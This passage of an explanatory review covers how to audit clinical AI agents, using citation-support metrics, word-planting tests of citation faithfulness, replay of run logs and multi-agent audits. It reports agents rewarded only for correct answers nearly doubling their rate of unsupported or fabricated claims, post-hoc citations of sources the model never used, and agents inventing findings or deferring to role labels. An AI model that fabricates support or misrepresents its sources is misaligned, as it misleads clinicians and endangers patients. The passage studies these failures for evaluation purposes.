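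An evaluator therefore splits the answer into single claims, pairs each one with its cited source, and asks a clinician or another LLM whether the source supports it. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes SourceCheckup, which automates this procedure. An LLM writes medical questions, the system under test answers them with sources, and software splits the answers into claims and checks each one. According to Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors*, an account of the earlier preprint, the team tested five models on 1,200 questions, which produced over 40,000 pairs of claims and sources. The LLM that judged the pairs agreed with the doctors' consensus more often than the doctors agreed with one another.

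The published version covers 58,000 pairs, according to *The Citation Accuracy Crisis*, a summary on the trade site Everything PR News. The cited sources failed to fully support 50% to 90% of responses, depending on the model. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported and nearly half of responses were not fully supported.

These two figures for GPT-4o suggest that unsupported statements cluster. If they were spread at random, only 17% of five-statement responses would be fully supported (0.7⁵), rather than about half. Some answers were probably well sourced throughout and others poorly sourced, so a reader can learn something about the rest of an answer by checking one citation. The models tested are now old, so the method is more useful today than the figures.

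Published papers have the same problem, though less often. *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles*, a review of 15 studies, reports that 14.5% of quotations misstate their source. Its definition differs from Wu and colleagues', so the figures are only roughly comparable, but a hospital should not set a vendor a target of zero such errors.

Claims about the patient need a stricter test, because a real laboratory result can come from the wrong admission. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) counts a claim as supported only if the cited evidence substantiates it, comes from the right patient and encounter, and fits the claim's timing. For example, a heart rate of 112 from last year's admission would not support a claim about the patient's heart rate this morning.

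A source can support a claim and still be unsuitable. *When fluency outpaces provenance* distinguishes whether a source supports a claim from whether it is adequate for the user's context and intended action. For example, a guideline for pregnant patients could support the agent's sentence about CT scans word for word but be the wrong source for a 64-year-old.

### Measuring support

Wang and colleagues score citation support with two numbers. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations, taken together, fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their statement at least partly. If the agent makes four statements and the citations fully support three, recall is 75%. If it attaches five citations and one doesn't support its statement at all, precision is 80%. An agent could raise its recall by attaching many citations to every statement, but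 its precision would usually fall.

The MedCite paper compares three ways of adding citations. In the first, the model reads retrieved documents and cites them as it writes. In the second, the model answers without retrieval, and software then searches PubMed for documents that match each finished sentence. The third is the paper's own method, in which the model cites what it has read and a second search then adds more sources. The table gives the results for GPT-4o on 618 biomedical yes/no questions.

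| When the system finds its citations | Answers correct | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before writing | 92.6% | 53.9% | 57.3% |
| After writing | 87.7% | 79.6% | 81.0% |
| Both (MedCite) | 92.6% | 84.9% | 83.9% |

Sources that MedCite found after the text was written supported it much better than the ones the model had read first. This is expected, because the second search looks for documents that resemble a particular sentence. But a document found only in that search cannot have influenced the sentence, so MedCite improves citation support partly by citing sources that the model did not use. Wang and colleagues also point out that a citation can support a statement that the model made up and that does not answer the question.

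Measured citation support also depends on which model judges the citations. Wang and colleagues compared several models' verdicts with those of doctors using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two doctors judging whether the citations fully supported a statement agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.83. Agreement with the doctors was 0.62 for the best model (a small general one from Mistral), 0.41 for GPT-4o, and only 0.26 for a model trained specifically for medical inference. A vendor that reports citation support should therefore also report how often its judging model agreed with clinicians.

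More recent systems still leave many claims only partly supported. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested agents on unsolved biomedical research questions. Of 4,649 citations to real papers, an LLM judge rated 37.4% as fully supporting the claim, 46.7% as partly supporting it and 15.9% as not supporting it. A second judge rated 10.6% as not supporting the claim. Both judges read only titles and abstracts, so they may have missed support in the full text. Sources are also harder to find for unsolved questions than for routine clinical ones.

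*The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* reports a much more favorable result for its own system. GPT-4.1 judged that only 1% of 200 cited abstracts explicitly contradicted the claim they were cited for. An abstract about an unrelated disease wouldn't contradict the claim either, so this result doesn't show how many abstracts supported their claims.

Buyers have less evidence about whether cited sources support the claims made by the products clinicians use. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), experts compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 on criteria that included source quality and verifiability. The resulting win rates rank the tools, but a tool can win every comparison and still make many unsupported claims.

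### Atomic fact-checking

The same splitting procedure can correct an answer before the doctor sees it. An atomic fact is the smallest statement that someone can verify on its own, such as "trastuzumab is indicated for HER2-positive breast cancer". Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026) used five steps for this in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*.

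1. The model answers the question from retrieved guideline passages.
2. It splits the answer into atomic facts.
3. The software retrieves seven passages for each fact, and the model labels the fact true or false. It also consults the question, which may contain details about the patient.
4. The model rewrites the false facts and checks them again, for up to three rounds.
5. It rewrites the whole answer with the corrected facts.

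Human experts checked the results on 215 questions. On 40 real cases from a tumour board (a meeting where specialists agree on a cancer patient's treatment), the procedure improved half the answers and made 7.5% worse. On 60 written test questions, it improved 10% and made none worse. The tumour-board result is less certain because one supervised rater assessed those cases, while four blinded physicians assessed the test questions.

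Outside the set used for tuning, 85% to 100% of the checker's "false" verdicts were right, but it found only about half of the false facts. The abstract gives a hallucination detection rate of 80%, which seems to come from the tuning set, where the checker caught 78% of all false facts. For hallucinations alone, the paper's results table gives 50% on the tuning set, 38% on the test questions and 25% on the tumour-board cases. A doctor may therefore see a passage linked to every fact even though some errors remain. A later section describes a trial of how this kind of checking affects clinicians.

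Atomic fact-checking mainly shows whether a source supports a claim, but it can also cause the source to be used. If the checker rewrites a false fact from a guideline passage, that passage influences the final text. The passage linked to a fact that the checker labels true doesn't change the text. At most, it would have led to a correction if it had contradicted the fact, and the detection rates suggest this would have happened about half the time.

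### Planting words in the wrong source

In 2025, Wallat and colleagues devised a method to test what a citation depends on by planting some of the model's own words in a source it did not cite. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026), Khan and Bhuyan reproduced the method in three steps with a smaller model.

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and ends every sentence with one citation.
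2. The experimenter copies four consecutive words from one sentence, adds them to the end of a passage that the model did not cite for it, and runs the model again.
3. The experimenter checks whether the model now cites the altered passage for that sentence.

In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still available.

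Wallat and colleagues reported how often models cited the altered passage. Khan and Bhuyan added a control, because a model might cite that passage anyway:

effect of planting = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

The control rate for the main measure is zero by design. Removing the four planted words restores the original input, and software that always picks the most probable token then reproduces the original answer, which did not cite that passage. The control matters much more when the experimenter plants the words in a passage that the answer already cites for another sentence. If any citation of the passage counts, models cited such passages in 100% of cases without the planted words and in 79% to 90% of cases with them, so the high rate after planting does not show that the words caused the citations.

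Khan and Bhuyan then asked whether training search agents by reinforcement learning makes their citations more faithful. In this training, a model tries many answers and a reward makes the successful ones more likely. They tested three agents developed from the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using rewards based mainly on whether the final answer was correct. The table shows how often planting moved the citation on four sets of general questions.

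| Question set | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

No agent was clearly better than the original model. The only statistically significant difference was on RAGTruth, where R-Search was 3 points worse. The study could reliably detect changes of about 7 points, so it might have missed a useful improvement from 14% to 10%. Khan and Bhuyan also switched off the agents' own searching to give every model the same passages. They acknowledge that agents might cite differently when they search for themselves.

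The percentages don't measure how many citations are unfaithful, although the paper describes them as estimates of this. A citation that stays in place after planting may still point to a passage the model did not need, as in the embolism example. Khan and Bhuyan also concede that a model that cites the altered passage may just be following the instruction to cite the passages, since the altered one now contains the model's words. This explanation is weak in the Ledger case, where the planted fragment breaks off before naming the role. The results do show that a few matching words can sometimes move a citation, even when a better source is available.

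### How one model decides to cite

*How Do LLMs Cite?* looks for the cause inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. The researchers ran each question twice, once with a document that answered it and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied activations from one run into the other (activation patching) and measured how much this shifted the model's preference between starting a citation and ending the sentence.

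One question was "What is the capital of Uganda?", and the document stated that Kampala is the capital of Uganda. After an early part of the model processed "Uganda" in the document, activations at the same word in the question carried a signal that the word had appeared before. Disrupting this signal disrupted the citation, and restoring the signal brought the citation back. Many other parts of the model contributed, but the activations at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the most decisive. The decision to cite depended heavily on matching names, and less than one would expect on the answer.

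Amplifying the relevant parts by 20% also made the model supply over 90% of the citations it had previously missed, with a negligible effect on whether its answers were correct. This shows that citing can be partly separate from answering. In a clinical agent, a similar mechanism might attach a guideline because "embolism" appears in both the question and the passage, but this is speculation, since the study used one small model and simple facts. The study also doesn't show how often a larger model cites a source it did not use.

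An auditor can get causal evidence of whether a model used a cited source by editing the source and running the model again. This works even with a commercial model whose internals she can't access. The paper argues that nobody can assess citation faithfulness from a model's inputs and outputs alone, but this is true of a single answer, not of a comparison between answers before and after an edit.

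### Rewarding supported claims

If rewards for correct answers do not improve citations, developers can reward support directly. Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *MedAgent-R1*, did this with a medical agent that searches guidelines, drug information and PubMed. It writes a list of claims with citations before it answers. During training, a second model estimates the probability that each claim follows from its cited source. Every claim must score above 0.7. If all do, the support score is their average, and if any fails, it is −0.5. The total reward is

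reward = correct × gate + 0.5 × support + 0.2 × relevance of searches − 0.1 × share of search limit used

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the gate is 1 only if the support score is positive. Suppose an agent answers correctly and its three claims score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85. The first two terms come to 1 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 1.45. If the third claim scores 0.30 instead, the agent gets no credit for its right answer, and the same two terms come to −0.25.

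Chen and colleagues compared three versions of the agent. They call a claim fabricated if it has no citation or does not follow from its cited source, so the term covers more than invented references. GPT-5.5 classified the claims, and doctors agreed with its classifications on 91% of a sample of 300.

| Training | Answers correct | Fabrication rate |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating good examples | 69.6% | 16.5% |
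| Then rewarding correct answers only | 74.6% | 31.8% |
| Then rewarding support as well | 75.1% | 4.7% |

Rewarding the agent only for correct answers nearly doubled its fabrication rate, though its accuracy rose. In one diabetes case, that version of the agent recommended the right drugs but claimed that one of them, empagliflozin, reduced major cardiovascular events by 38%. The trial found a 14% reduction in those events, and the 38% figure was for cardiovascular deaths. The gate accounts for much of the improvement, since removing it while still rewarding support raised the fabrication rate from 4.7% to 12.8%.

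Chen and colleagues measured a fabrication rate of 25.2% for Search-R1 and 17.7% for the original Qwen model with ordinary retrieval, whereas Khan and Bhuyan found no clear difference between the two models. The results are compatible because Chen and colleagues measured support while Search-R1 ran its own searches, and Khan and Bhuyan measured the effect of planted words on a fixed set of passages. Search-R1 had also not been trained on medical questions.

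The fabrication rate measures whether cited sources support the claims, and Chen and colleagues say their method cannot force the agent to use those sources. They tested use separately on 800 questions by replacing everything the agent retrieved with results for unrelated questions. Accuracy was then 58.5% for the version rewarded for support and 69.4% for the version rewarded only for correct answers, so the first version evidently relied more on what it retrieved.

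The paper reports drops of 16.6 and 5.2 points from normal accuracy. The sizes of these drops are less certain because the normal figures match the full-benchmark averages to two decimals, so they may not come from the same 800 questions. The experiment also shows only that the retrieved material as a whole affected the answers, not that a particular source influenced the claim that cites it.

Greater dependence on sources is a weakness when they are missing. When Chen and colleagues removed all the retrieved material, the agent rewarded for support fell to 54.6%, compared with 67.8% for the other agent. A hospital that buys such an agent should test what it does when a search fails.

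### Whether support is enough for a clinician

Arguably, the doctor does not need to know whether a source influenced the agent. If the guideline is current, applies to her patient and recommends a CT, she has a good reason to order one, however the agent arrived at its advice. Doctors themselves often recall the right treatment and look up the reference afterwards. The FDA's criterion that the doctor be able to review the basis for the advice rests on the same assumption.

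This argument is largely right for a doctor who reads the source and decides on its merits. It fails when the agent has found contrary evidence and left it out. Suppose a patient has very poor kidney function, and the agent retrieves both the guideline and the hospital's radiology protocol, which advises a different scan for such patients. If the agent cites only the guideline, the citation passes the check because the guideline supports the claim, but the doctor still gets bad advice.

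One could reasonably defend the argument by defining support as support from all the relevant evidence, but citation precision and the fabrication rate do not measure that. *CliniCARE-Bench* also scores evidence coverage, meaning whether the agent found and reported the evidence the case requires. Chen and colleagues compare the agent's claims with a list that doctors compiled from a shared pool of documents. Both methods require someone to decide in advance what the agent should have reported. For an individual patient, the run log is more useful because it shows which documents the agent retrieved but did not cite.

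The argument is also weaker for sources that a system looks for after it has written its claim. Suppose such a search finds a supporting abstract for 95% of correct claims and 60% of wrong ones. If 80% of the agent's claims are correct, finding an abstract raises the probability that a claim is correct from 80% to only 86%. These numbers are invented, but PubMed is large enough that someone looking for agreement will often find it. A doctor who reads only the abstract she is shown cannot tell whether the system would have found an equally good one for the opposite advice.

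Whether an agent uses its sources also matters when the evidence changes. If a new edition of the guideline recommends a different first test, the hospital will update its library and expect the agent's advice to change. The agent in the embolism example would probably keep recommending the CT and cite the new edition for it, as it did with the edited passage. The hospital could have discovered this problem before the update by editing a passage and running the agent again, but not from the support figures it had then.

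## Replaying an agent's whole work-up

Editing one guideline and running the agent again shows how that guideline affects the final advice. The advice also depends on what information the agent gathered beforehand. In the invented embolism case, suppose the agent never requests the chest X-ray and recommends antibiotics for pneumonia, citing the patient's breathlessness and low oxygen. The patient has both, and deleting either might well change the advice, so the explanation could pass a deletion test. The agent's mistake was skipping the X-ray, which would have been clear and made pneumonia less likely. An auditor cannot discover this by deleting findings, because the agent never had the X-ray result.

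An early choice also affects later ones. Without an X-ray as evidence against it, pneumonia stays at the top of the agent's list, a sputum culture looks like the sensible next test, and the agent no longer considers the CT. To explain the recommendation, a reviewer has to return to the step where the agent could have requested the X-ray, see what it knew and what else it could have done, and rerun the agent from there.

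### What a run log must hold

The reviewer needs five things from the log to rerun a step.

1. The state, meaning the exact text the model received at that step, including its instructions and all earlier results. A summary will not do, because the model's choice can depend on wording.
2. The options the agent had. Without them, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent passed over the X-ray or had no tool for requesting it.
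3. The tool output, word for word, including errors and replies that a result was unavailable. The patient's record may have changed since.
4. The model version and its settings, such as temperature.
5. The rule that turned the model's output into an action, for example a threshold for ordering tests, a step limit, or a safety check that blocked a drug.

A reviewer can give the same model the stored state, with or without a certain finding, and see what it chooses. Finding out where a different choice would have led is harder, because the agent may then ask for results that nobody recorded. In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on the records of past hospital admissions. A report existed for 72% of the CT scans it requested, 63% of the ultrasounds and only 15% of the MRI scans. For the rest, the software could only reply that the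 scan was unavailable. A rerun on an old record is therefore largely limited to tests that the hospital's doctors ordered.

A complete log shows what the agent did, in what order, and what each tool returned. It can also rule out some influences. For example, the surgeon's note cannot have influenced the model if the note appears nowhere in the text the model received. Finding the note in that text, however, does not prove that it made a difference.

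"Traceable" reasoning can also mean reasoning linked to medical sources, as in DeepRare, an agent for diagnosing rare diseases. Bao and colleagues object that such links do not establish how individual patient findings affect a decision. A physician could approve every step and its source and still not know whether the diagnosis would have been different if a given finding had been absent.

### Feature scores and run logs

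*From Features to Actions* compares two ways of explaining why a system succeeded or failed. Feature attribution scores how much each input contributed to an output. Trace-based diagnosis looks for faults in the run log.

The researchers first applied attribution to a simple classifier that sorts job adverts into IT jobs and others. It worked as intended, since the ranking of influential words changed little when they slightly altered the input (rank correlation 0.86). They then tested agents on 50 airline customer-service tasks and 33 web-research tasks. GPT-5 checked each log for six kinds of fault without being told whether the task had succeeded. In the airline tasks, it flagged the agent for losing track of the task's state in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. In the web tasks, it flagged a poor choice of tool in 48% of failed runs and in neither of the two successful ones.

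To compare the approaches, the researchers reduced each airline run to its six flags and trained a small model to predict success from them. They applied SHAP, a widely used attribution method, to that model. SHAP ranked the kinds of fault by importance across all the runs, with departing from the user's goal first and losing track of the state second. The researchers could locate the fault in a particular run from the flagged log, but not from SHAP.

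This illustrates the difference well, but it is a weak comparison. The researchers applied SHAP to the six yes-or-no flags, not to the logs or the agent's own model, so it could not identify a step. The samples are also small. The airline percentages correspond to 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones, although the paper elsewhere reports 22 failures and 28 successes. A difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time in a single comparison, and the study made six comparisons on these tasks.

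A fault in the log may also have been harmless. GPT-5 flagged incorrect tool calls more often in successful airline runs (45%) than in failed ones (32%). The paper describes its conclusions as mainly correlational and recommends replay as a check. For example, one could correct the flagged step, let the agent continue, and see whether it now succeeds. Hospitals could try the study's method, but none of the tasks was medical, so the faults they find may differ.

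### An agent built from recorded choices

An ordinary agent's log often lacks the options and the rule, because the model writes its next action as text. Bao and colleagues designed Decision2Care to record both. It divides the work between a decision model, which returns probabilities and writes no text, and a controller, ordinary software with fixed rules.

The controller asks the model two kinds of typed questions. For a Choice, the model gives a probability for each of several named options, and the probabilities add up to 1. For a Noul, it gives the probability that one statement is true, for example that a certain laboratory test should be ordered now. The controller carries out the most probable action in a Choice and accepts the statement in a Noul if its probability is 0.5 or more.

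The main decision model is Jev, a product of the company TypeSafe AI. A general LLM can also do the job. Bao and colleagues gave each option a letter, read the log probability ℓ that the LLM assigned to each letter as its next token, and rescaled the results to add up to 1:

p(option k) = exp(ℓₖ) / Σ exp(ℓⱼ)

If the letters for three options have probabilities of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 as the next token, the options get 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10.

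A work-up then proceeds in rounds.

1. The model receives the patient's history and all results so far. It gives a probability to each remaining action: examine the patient, check vital signs, order laboratory tests, order imaging, review home medication, or make the final diagnosis.
2. The controller carries out the most probable action. If this is laboratory tests, for example, a Choice ranks the groups of tests and a Noul decides on each test within a group.
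3. The software adds the recorded results to the state, and the next round begins.
4. The rounds end when the final diagnosis is the most probable action, when no other action remains, or after 30 actions. The model then works down the standard classification of diseases, from chapter to individual code.

A case takes 233 questions on average. The log records each question, along with the state, the probabilities and the rule the controller applied. The same design covers treatment. For a patient with appendicitis and a listed allergy to the antibiotic cefaclor, the agent first chose metronidazole with ceftriaxone. Its allergy check flagged ceftriaxone and then the replacement, cefazolin. A third combination, with ciprofloxacin, passed the check. A reviewer can see all three choices and both flags.

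### Accuracy and speed

Bao and colleagues compared Decision2Care with MIRA-v2, a text-writing agent that questions a simulated patient and orders tests in a virtual health record. They ran each system five times on 546 emergency admissions covering 12 diseases at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

| | Decision2Care | MIRA-v2, GPT-OSS-120B | MIRA-v2, GLM-5 | MIRA-v2, Claude Sonnet 5 |
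|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 86.5% | 86.1% | 89.9% | 91.7% |
| Median time per work-up | 2.2 s | 92.7 s | 92.4 s | 100.1 s |
| Cost per work-up | $0.002 | $0.038 | $0.127 | $0.146 |

Two of the three text-writing agents were more accurate than Decision2Care, and neither difference is likely to be due to chance. More than half of the gap came from cholecystitis, an inflammation of the gallbladder, which Decision2Care often coded as gallstones without inflammation. When a general LLM, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, replaced Jev, accuracy on cholecystitis rose from 77.7% to 87.8%, so the typed questions themselves are probably not the cause. Overall accuracy with Qwen was still only 87.2%.

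Decision2Care also had an advantage in the comparison because it received the recorded history directly, which in 164 cases included information about the patient's course in the emergency department. MIRA-v2 had to obtain the history from a simulated patient whose instructions restricted sharing such information.

An auditor who replays a work-up 50 times with a finding and 50 times without it would wait less than four minutes for Decision2Care and pay about 24 cents. The same 100 runs on MIRA-v2 would take more than two and a half hours if they ran one after another, and would cost between $4 and $15. A hospital could replay MIRA-v2 this way after a serious error, but not for every patient.

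### One patient's embolism, step by step

One of the 546 patients had pain in the upper right abdomen shortly after gallbladder removal, and the history listed acute cholecystitis as the reason for the surgery. When Bao and colleagues asked the model for a differential diagnosis from the history alone, it gave cholecystitis a probability of 0.89, even though the gallbladder was gone, and pulmonary embolism 0.05. The probability of embolism had risen to 0.45 by the time the agent had the abdominal CT report, and it rose to 0.96 with the chest CT report. The agent reached the correct diagnosis in all five runs.

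A reviewer can learn more from this sequence than from a paragraph of reasons for the final diagnosis. It shows that the starting point was poor and that stopping after the abdominal CT would have been too early.

Bao and colleagues obtained these probabilities after the run by asking the model a separate question at each step, using the reconstructed state. The controller never used the answers. It chose each action from the probabilities of the actions themselves, which are also in the log. The rise to 0.96 therefore shows how the model's assessment changed, but the earlier figure of 0.45 did not directly cause the agent to order the chest CT.

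Bao and colleagues also chose this patient as an illustration, from cases in which the leading diagnosis was wrong at first and became right after a guideline-recommended test. Across all the admissions, the true disease ranked first in the differential in 71.4% of runs with the history alone and in 93.3% after the work-up. New results changed the leading diagnosis from wrong to right in 22.7% of cases and from right to wrong in 0.7%.

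In 1,009 of the 2,730 runs, at least one step raised the probability of the true disease by 0.20 or more. The largest rise came after a guideline test in 75.3% of these runs, compared with about 30% if actions were picked at random. This is good evidence that the model usually responded to the results that ought to matter, although a rise after a test does not by itself show that the final diagnosis depended on that test.

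### Taking results out of the chart

To test that dependence, Bao and colleagues removed one source of evidence at a time from each finished chart and asked the model to diagnose the patient again. Removing CT reports lowered accuracy by 24.4 points among the 303 patients who had them, and removing ultrasound reports lowered it by 16.4 points among 146 patients. Removing routine blood tests, the physical examination or the vital signs changed accuracy by 1.3 points or less.

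The clearest result was for pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas that raises the enzymes lipase and amylase in the blood. Among the 37 pancreatitis patients with results for these enzymes, removing those results lowered accuracy by 54.1 percentage points, which is 20 fewer correct diagnoses. Removing any other single source left accuracy unchanged. The diagnoses evidently depended on the tests a doctor would expect.

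This experiment changed only the last step. If the laboratory had never returned a lipase result, the agent might have ordered a CT scan and found the pancreatitis that way. The 54 points therefore measure how much the final diagnosis relied on the enzymes, not how many patients the agent would have misdiagnosed without the test. Overlapping information may also have hidden the influence of other sources.

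When Bao and colleagues reran complete work-ups without the patient's history, accuracy fell from 86.5% to 59.4%. It fell to 22.2% when they replaced the results that confirm each disease with normal ones. The agent could look for other evidence in these reruns, but it rarely recovered from the false normal results.

### Four confident errors

After each work-up, Bao and colleagues asked the model how likely its diagnosis was to be the admission's principal diagnosis. They treated answers of 0.70 or more as confident and sent all other cases to a clinician for review. In the run they examined in detail, the agent was confident in its diagnosis for 269 of the 546 patients, and 265 of those diagnoses were correct. Of its 71 errors, 67 were in cases sent for review.

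For the four confident errors, Bao and colleagues recalculated the confidence at every stage of the work-up. In all four, it jumped at one imaging report, from between 0.23 and 0.47 to between 0.72 and 0.85. They then removed that report and repeated the diagnosis.

| Recorded diagnosis | Agent's diagnosis | Diagnosis without the report |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatitis caused by gallstones | Cholecystitis | Still wrong |
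| Cholecystitis | Gallstones without cholecystitis | Correct |
| Cholecystitis | Blocked bile duct | Correct |
| Cholecystitis | Bleeding into the abdomen | Correct |

In the pancreatitis case, the ultrasound report described findings "compatible with acute cholecystitis", and the agent adopted that wording as its diagnosis. It had never ordered pancreatic enzyme tests. Adding the recorded lipase result did not change the diagnosis, but it lowered the agent's confidence to 0.62, low enough that a clinician would have reviewed the case. The agent's confidence had jumped because of the ultrasound report and stayed high because the enzyme result was missing.

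The last case is arguably not a medical error. The CT scan was taken the day after the patient's gallbladder operation, and its report described a haematoma (a collection of blood). The agent coded the bleeding, while the hospital had recorded the cholecystitis that led to the operation.

Removing ultrasound reports from all the charts lost far more correct diagnoses than it gained, so tracing an error to one report is not enough reason to stop relying on such reports. A better response would be to get a second reading when the diagnosis depends on a single report, which Bao and colleagues also suggest for CT.

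### What the probabilities leave unexplained

Decision2Care can explain its actions exactly, but not the probabilities they depend on. If the log shows that the agent ordered a test because the probability reached 0.5, that is the actual reason, because the controller has no other rule for ordering one. The log doesn't show why the model gave that probability, and the decision model is as opaque as the LLM in a text-writing agent. A reviewer can change the state and see how the probability changes, which identifies influential findings but not how the model combined them.

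Replay is also not perfectly repeatable, because Jev can give different answers to identical requests. A reviewer therefore has to ask even a single stored question more than once. Bao and colleagues also tried a newer version of Jev, which diagnosed 85.6% of cases correctly, close to the original figure. An individual patient's probabilities could still differ between the two versions.

The agent chooses from options fixed in advance, so it cannot invent a test, but it also cannot propose a sensible one that its developers left out. Its final diagnosis could be any code in the classification, but the differential covered only the 12 diseases in the study and "other". Every patient in the study had one of those diseases, unlike patients in an emergency department. Changing the wording, the order of options or the format of the record altered accuracy by at most 2.1 points, which is reassuring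 about average performance.

A log like this is much better than a transcript for a reviewer. It helps a ward doctor less, because it contains a probability rather than a reason, and she would still need to read the results behind it. Bao and colleagues used only past records and call for prospective studies of how clinicians would use the log.

### Whether the agent had seen enough evidence

The missing lipase test is an example of decisive evidence that an agent never obtained. Dai, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *CDEG*, examined how often such gaps lead to errors in a text-writing agent built on Gemini-3-Flash-Preview. The agent worked through 200 hospital cases by questioning a simulated patient and requesting results, and misdiagnosed 117.

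GPT-5.5 then audited each failed run in two passes. In the first, it listed the evidence the agent had obtained, without access to the agent's diagnosis or the correct one. In the second, it received both diagnoses and judged whether the evidence was enough to tell them apart.

| Evidence before the wrong diagnosis | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete: key evidence was missing | 59 | 50% |
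| Sufficient: the agent had it but did not use it properly | 44 | 38% |
| Conflicting: it supported competing diagnoses | 14 | 12% |

If these judgements are right, an explanation of the final answer would miss the main fault in half the errors. The shares are uncertain, though, because GPT-5.5 made the judgements, not clinicians. It also knew the correct diagnosis in the second pass, and knowing the answer often makes evidence look sufficient or a missing test look decisive.

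Bao and colleagues used a better procedure to test an agent, Decision2Care, on a different task, predicting whether a patient would die. Three intensive-care clinicians marked the records they considered essential before they saw which ones the agent had read. The agent had read 92.8% of the available records they marked, although it opened only about half of all the records in a typical case. A hospital could follow the same order when auditing diagnoses.

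Dai and colleagues also tried to correct both main faults. They ran agents four times on each of 573 other cases and compared failed runs with similar successful runs on the same patient. They treated every difference in evidence as a candidate explanation for the failure. To test a candidate, they asked GPT-5.5 to choose between the two runs' diagnoses before and after they added the finding, or drew attention to it if the agent already had it. They kept a finding only if it changed the choice in the expected direction whichever diagnosis was listed first. Of the 2,271 candidates, 692 passed, so most of the differences were not shown to matter.

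During a new work-up, the resulting system, CDEG, uses these findings to prompt an agent to obtain missing evidence or reconsider evidence it already has. The table shows how the Gemini agent performed on the 200 cases with each kind of prompt. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

| Prompts | Correct diagnoses | Errors corrected | Correct diagnoses spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
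| None | 83 | – | – |
| Obtain missing evidence | 87 | 23 | 19 |
| Reconsider existing evidence | 95 | 35 | 23 |
| Both | 106 | 39 | 16 |

Both kinds of prompt together helped considerably. On their own, prompts to obtain missing evidence added only four correct diagnoses, which is surprising if missing evidence caused half the errors. The hospital may never have performed the missing tests, or the audit may have overestimated how decisive they were. Some diagnoses would also change by chance on a second run without either prompt, and Dai and colleagues do not report how many.

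Another limit of the test for influential findings is that it shows which findings changed GPT-5.5's preference between two diagnoses, not which ones determined the original agent's decision. Identifying those requires changing the evidence in that agent's own run.

### Agreement among several agents

Some systems give a case to several LLM agents, which play different specialists, discuss it and agree on an answer. A doctor may take this agreement as a sign that several experts have checked the evidence. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the agents had checked it.

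The researchers sampled 720 logs from six multi-agent systems that answered medical questions, some with images, and listed ten recurring failures. An LLM auditor then looked for these failures in 14,400 cases as the systems worked, without intervening. The table shows some of the results.

| Failure | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Agents repeat their first views instead of rechecking the evidence | 98.4% |
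| The final synthesis relies on an agent's role instead of evidence | 28.8% |
| An agent reports a finding that is not in the case | 16.6% |
| Agents choose the same answer for incompatible reasons, and the synthesis ignores this | 5.5% |
| An incorrect majority overrides a correct minority | 5.1% |

Medical experts rejected 48 of the 200 flags they checked, so the percentages are approximate. The first percentage also makes the problem look worse than it is, because a single repetition anywhere in the discussion counts, and the repeated view may be correct. But an agent that only repeats itself adds no independent support.

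In one case, three specialists all chose option E, but they used incompatible rules for staging cancer in the lymph nodes. The agent that wrote the synthesis dismissed the differences as a matter of terminology. A doctor who saw only the unanimous answer would not know that at least some of the reasoning behind it had to be wrong.

In another failure, an agent examining a pathology image initially chose the right answer but mistook the specimen's label for a surgical clamp. Later agents built on this description, and the group unanimously agreed on a wrong answer. Zhu and colleagues explain that information about where a claim came from can be lost as it passes between agents. The next agent receives a sentence about a clamp without any sign that it hasn't been checked against the image. A log that stores only messages preserves this sentence, but a reviewer also needs to know which agent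 introduced it and what source that agent was using.

Reliance on role was more common in later rounds. The auditor flagged it in 35% of first-round syntheses, 63% in the second round and 69% in the third. Part of the increase may be a selection effect, because discussions that reach a third round are presumably those with persistent disagreement. In one case about a pelvic CT scan, two specialists kept answer A, but the synthesis followed the agent labelled "Radiology" and changed the answer to B.

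Here the auditor infers why the synthesis favoured B but cannot prove it from the log, because the radiology agent may simply have had the more convincing argument. To test whether the label mattered, the auditor could swap the labels so that the same argument for B comes from "Surgery", leave everything else unchanged, and repeat the synthesis many times. If the system then chooses A more often, the label influenced the result. To test whether the clamp caused the error in the pathology case, the auditor would delete the false description from the first agent's message and rerun the discussion.

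Zhu and colleagues tested systems that answered benchmark questions but did not order tests or search patient records. They acknowledge that agents with tools may fail in additional ways. Such agents also have more chances to lose track of where information came from, since a laboratory value may pass through a tool, a summary and two other agents before it reaches the final recommendation.

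## Looking for the decision inside the model

A reviewer can remove a finding and run the agent again to see whether the recommendation changes, but this test does not show how the model got from the finding to the recommendation. Researchers look for that process in the model's activations. Some methods show only where the model drew information from or what information the activations contain, while others change the activations and can show what the output depends on.

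### Attention and SHAP

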